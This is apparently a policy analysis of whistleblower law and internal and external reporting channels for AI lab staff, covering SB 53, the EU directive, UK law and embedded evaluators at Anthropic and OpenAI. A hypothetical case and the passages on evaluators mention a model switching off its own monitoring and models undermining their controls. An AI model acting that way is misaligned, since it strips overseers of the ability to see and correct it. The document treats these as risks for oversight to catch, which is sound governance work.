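Coxon's resignation in September largely prompted talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to people involved whose accounts LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Five days after the talks became public, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a different AI bill. Neither effort was mainly about whistleblowers, though Klobuchar and Hawley had both co-sponsored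 S. 1792.

The Senate talks could even leave some employees with less protection than they have now. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft bill would also override state AI laws. SB 53 itself provides that federal law can displace it. If Congress overrode SB 53 without adding protections of its own, California's safety researchers would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They would probably keep the protection of section 1102.5, a general employment law, but could no longer use it to report breaches of SB 53.

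The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. In late September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with four commitments, one of which was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but an employee cannot go to court to enforce a moral commitment. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by three advocates for whistleblowers, says that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang two days after the signing. The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI broke the accord, since a company can work with an evaluator and still punish an employee who shares too much with that evaluator.

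In November members of both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. In its announcement, the committee described the text as based on its June bill and the version the House had passed, and did not mention whistleblowers. An amendment meant for the Senate floor would normally enter such a text only if the negotiators added it. Neither chamber is known to have voted on S. 1792 itself.

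### The European Union

Article 87 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so procedures and penalties vary.

The directive still requires a breach, but the AI Act makes one easier to show than it would be in most American states. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A researcher who thinks a company is ignoring a serious danger can therefore usually describe it as a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats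 the purpose of an EU law without technically violating it.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help with a report. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, and they may report it inside the company or directly to an authority. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets its staff reply. For the tool's first eight months, someone who used it to report a breach of only the AI Act did not have the directive's protection against retaliation.

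If the employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. This favours employees more than the Californian rule, under which they must first prove that the report contributed to the harm.

The directive also protects some people who go to the press. Usually, they must first have reported to an authority, and nobody must have taken appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. They may go public straight away if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for instance because officials are colluding with the company.

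A researcher in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office, but might find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer. The directive is most useful to people who work in the European offices of American companies or for European developers such as Mistral.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no whistleblower law for AI, but its general law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, does not always require a violation. Workers can report that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered if they reasonably believe this and believe, also reasonably, that the report is in the public interest. This is important for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

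The word "likely" may exclude warnings about improbable disasters. In *Kraus v Penwell*, a 2003 case about a different part of the same section, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as "more probable than not". A researcher who believes that a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster might fail that test, although most people would want to hear the warning. The researcher would have a better claim if the company was also breaking a legal duty or concealing evidence.

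A worker can report to the employer or to a regulator on a government list. Disclosure to anyone else, including a newspaper, must meet stricter conditions. The worker must believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. In most cases they must also have already raised the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, and a tribunal must consider the disclosure reasonable. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious failure. Compensation for workers unfairly dismissed for whistleblowing has no upper limit.

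### One document sent to four recipients

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a large frontier developer finds that a model the company uses internally has been switching off its own monitoring. She reasonably believes the model could carry out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. Her managers know about the result but have done nothing. She removes the code, customer names and training details from her test report, then sends it to her manager, the state attorney general, a third-party evaluator under contract with the company, and a newspaper. The company has not authorised her to share the report externally.

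The table shows whether each law would protect each disclosure if she worked in the place concerned.

| Law | Manager | State attorney general | Third-party evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York: Labor Law section 740 (the RAISE Act adds no protection) | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to tell the employer | No | No |
| Illinois: Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if a supervisor there informs the company | No |
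| United States: S. 1792, if enacted | Yes | Probably, as a law enforcement agency | No | No |
| European Union: Whistleblower Directive | Yes | No equivalent; she could use a national authority or the AI Office | Not normally | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |
| United Kingdom: Employment Rights Act | Yes | No equivalent; she could use a listed regulator | Only if company procedure allows it or she meets the stricter conditions | Only if she meets the stricter conditions |

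In California, her job matters as much as who receives the disclosure. If she were a pretraining engineer, SB 53 would protect none of the four disclosures. Section 1102.5 could still protect the first two if the model's behaviour showed that the company was breaking the law, for instance by ignoring its published framework.

If the law does not protect disclosures to a particular recipient, editing the report does not change that. Editing does make a trade-secret claim less likely to succeed, and it shows that she was careful, which could help persuade a British tribunal that going to a newspaper was reasonable. But if she removed too much, the attorney general might be unable to tell whether the danger was real.

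SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives a relevant test result to an outside evaluator unless she also gives it to an official or a manager. This gap is the most surprising one, because the evaluator may understand the test better than any official, and the company has already trusted it with some secrets. The law also requires large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Legislators could add evaluators to the list of recipients, perhaps only those under contract with the company and bound to keep its secrets. A company might then hire fewer evaluators or choose more compliant ones, so the change would work best where the law also required independent testing.

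Sending the document to all four also weakens her position. If the company dismissed her a week later and said it was for sending the document to the newspaper, she could still win under SB 53 by showing that her report to the attorney general contributed to the decision. But the company would then have a good chance of proving that it would have dismissed anyone who sent an internal test report to a journalist. If she had written only to her manager and the attorney general, the company would have needed another reason to dismiss her.

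## Reporting channels inside and outside the company

An employee who wants to use a legal protection still needs someone to report to. The companies largely decide who receives complaints, who investigates them and which outsiders may talk to staff.

### What the *Right to Warn* letter asked for

The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risk, and to stop threatening critics' vested equity. It called for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked companies to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.

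The most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore prevent most public disclosures by building a channel that its employees trusted.

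Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. In a post on the letter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Nanda as saying that he had nothing to warn about at either company and had signed partly to show that the demand was not only about OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

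The signatories objected to confidentiality agreements as well as to the law's focus on illegal acts. They said the agreements left staff free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, added that the public relied mainly on companies' voluntary safety commitments and had no good way to tell whether companies kept them. An employee who saw the company break one could report it only to the company. Hilton also said that the agreements OpenAI's staff signed on joining had once put their vested equity at risk if they were dismissed for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had since withdrawn that term.

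### Achiam's objection and the replies to it

Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment group, agreed that whistleblower protections were necessary but called the letter a serious error. He wrote that disclosing confidential information from an AI company could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive. In his view, the letter would let safety staff decide for themselves what to disclose. He thought it would have been enough to ask for the freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

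Achiam also worried about trust between colleagues. He said that company leaders had long allowed staff to talk publicly about AI catastrophe as long as they did not share confidential information. In his view, if safety researchers claimed a right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would lose their influence over launches.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this had not been her experience. Colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This only partly answers Achiam, who also worried that researchers would publicise the dispute afterwards. Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the aim was a reporting procedure that people would actually use. Zvi added that companies would probably not build one unless they faced consequences for not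 doing so.

Achiam exaggerated what the letter asked for, since the letter put conditions on disclosure. But it did not specify who would decide whether a company's process was adequate or had failed. Achiam's objection is largely right if each employee decides, but if the company decides, it can always declare its process adequate, which makes the promise worthless. The independent organisation that the signatories proposed could perhaps have decided, but the letter did not assign it that role.

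Zvi supported the other three requests but thought this one would do more harm than good. He suggested that an employee facing a true emergency should break the rules and accept dismissal, but that companies should not sue or blacklist anyone for doing so. This would be hard on the employee. It would also make disclosures rare, as he intended.

Achiam's single condition works only if staff and managers agree about what is confidential. OpenAI's later dispute with Korbak over his communication with METR suggests they may disagree.

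### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, months after the press had exposed its exit agreements. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

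Publishing the policy helps even employees who could read it at work, because they can check the procedures without revealing their interest to the company. It also lets lawyers and prospective employees look for gaps.

OpenAI's system includes a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic's best-known channel covered only concerns about compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, and not complaints that the policy itself was too weak. Askell mentioned in 2024 that staff could report compliance concerns through an anonymous hotline. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Anthropic promised in that version to protect staff who made reports against retaliation and to provide a route to the board for complaints about the officer.

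Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires their boards' audit committees to accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing. Both companies also forbid retaliation in their general codes of conduct. Neither arrangement was designed for a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 mentioned employees' right to tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which leaves out serious but less immediate dangers.

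SB 53 narrowed these differences in January 2026 by requiring large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous reporting channel. Companies can still decide whether engineers outside safety, contractors and former employees may use it, and who investigates the complaints. The law does not require companies to publish the outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether a company investigated a complaint well or just closed it.

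### Board committees and conflicts of interest

Internal investigators work for the company they are investigating. A company lawyer represents the company, and a human resources manager may report to the executive named in the complaint. Internal investigators can still be honest, and they know where to find the records, but they have little to gain from concluding that their employer should delay a valuable product.

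A board committee is more independent because directors can overrule the chief executive. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the members, so any complaint to it about his decisions would also have gone to him. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns.

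The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. After a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so a delay that reduced OpenAI's value would also make the foundation poorer. This conflict of interest is weaker than a product manager's, because the committee's members do not have to meet a launch date. Directors also get most of their information from executives. Employees can correct a misleading account if the company lets them contact directors safely.

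Aschenbrenner says he received a warning for sharing his security memo with OpenAI's board, and that human resources called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. If his account is accurate, he could in principle take concerns to the board, but managers could punish him for doing so. A board could reduce this risk by requiring its own approval before anyone disciplines an employee who has recently written to it.

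### Assessors inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to that of employees. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that evaluators had mostly tested models from outside before release, while many risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally. It recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating disagreements.

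Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but can require them to remove information in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

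Anthropic had more control over METR's earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

For the next report, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators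 wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers advance faster.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, not only the categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. Its reason for the redactions is plausible, because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But those details would also let readers check METR's conclusion. METR partly made up for the omissions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing.

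### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

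Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant any further access they request, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

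In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
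|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A few models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Company's power to redact | Set categories only | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
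| Other limits on publication | No veto by the company | Restrictions on using what employees say | No results about internal-only models |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A short delay can be sensible if a report describes an unrepaired security flaw. But a warning about a model's launch could be useless if it is published after the launch.

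The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important limit in Transluce's agreement, because outsiders know least about these models and employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly fear them most. The Safety and Security Committee will receive all findings unredacted. If Transluce finds something alarming in an unreleased model, the directors should learn of it, but the public may have to rely on them to act.

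### How independent the assessors are

METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for this work, though the companies cover costs such as computing. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and wrote in 2024 that she had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest.

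Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that this was not enough. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

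The October terms removed Anthropic's veto over publication, but METR still lacks the powers of a bank examiner, to whom Anthropic compares it. Unlike a bank, which cannot expel its regulator, an AI company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies had affected its work, including how it resisted redactions and handled some unflattering claims. This admission makes METR more credible but also confirms Gyges's point about dependence. A law requiring companies to admit qualified evaluators would reduce this dependence, particularly if companies could not choose the evaluators.

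### What assessors can learn from staff

Embedded assessors can find some problems without an employee reporting them. An assessor who compares an agent's logs with the monitoring alerts can see when the monitor missed something. With suitable access, an assessor might have found the weak monitoring that two OpenAI employees reportedly warned about before the Hugging Face break-in, without exposing any employee to accusations of disloyalty.

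Assessors are less likely to discover on their own that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting, or that a team dropped a study because it expected the lawyers to object, so they depend on people to tell them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

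OpenAI's condition guards against mistakes and rumours in what employees say, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about its own conduct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. If the system logs show the change, Apollo can publish it, subject to redaction. If the only evidence is what the engineer heard the manager say, OpenAI would have to confirm the story before Apollo could publish it, and would probably have to ask who had been in the room.

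METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, a small enough group for colleagues to guess who had said what. This exposes employees to the risk that assessors were supposed to remove.

Encouraging staff to talk is useful, but it does not give them a legal right to do so. Korbak's official role in METR's investigation did not save his job at OpenAI. A written instruction to cooperate would help, especially if it listed the permitted subjects and methods of communication, because the company could not easily claim that an employee who followed it had mishandled information. The company could also promise not to ask assessors for the names of the people they interviewed.

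### Independent legal and technical advice

An employee who is unsure whether a concern is serious, or whether the law protects reporting it, may need advice before using any of these channels. What someone tells a lawyer to get legal advice is ordinarily confidential, so a lawyer is a much safer first contact than a journalist or a friend at another company. A lawyer can explain which recipients the employee can report to with legal protection and which documents the employee should not copy.

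The clearest evidence that AI staff use legal help comes from cases at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free in 2024, according to Zvi. The people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts that year also acted through a lawyer, which allowed them to stay publicly anonymous. The SEC's rules require anonymous informants to have a lawyer if they want to qualify for an award.

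Hilton pointed other employees to the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and to the Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide. Free help matters because employees may need it before they lose their salaries, and a dispute about equity can cost more than most people can afford. But a lawyer may not be able to judge whether a test result is dangerous.

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an insider put a technical question anonymously to independent experts without disclosing confidential information. For example, a researcher could ask whether a kind of monitoring failure is common, without naming the company or the model. The expert could then help the researcher explain the danger to a regulator, or avoid an unnecessary dispute if the result seems harmless.

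Experts need details to give a good answer. "Is it dangerous if a model deceives its testers?" is too vague to be useful, but a precise question about an unusual training method could identify the company and reveal a secret. A researcher with such a question should probably see the lawyer first.
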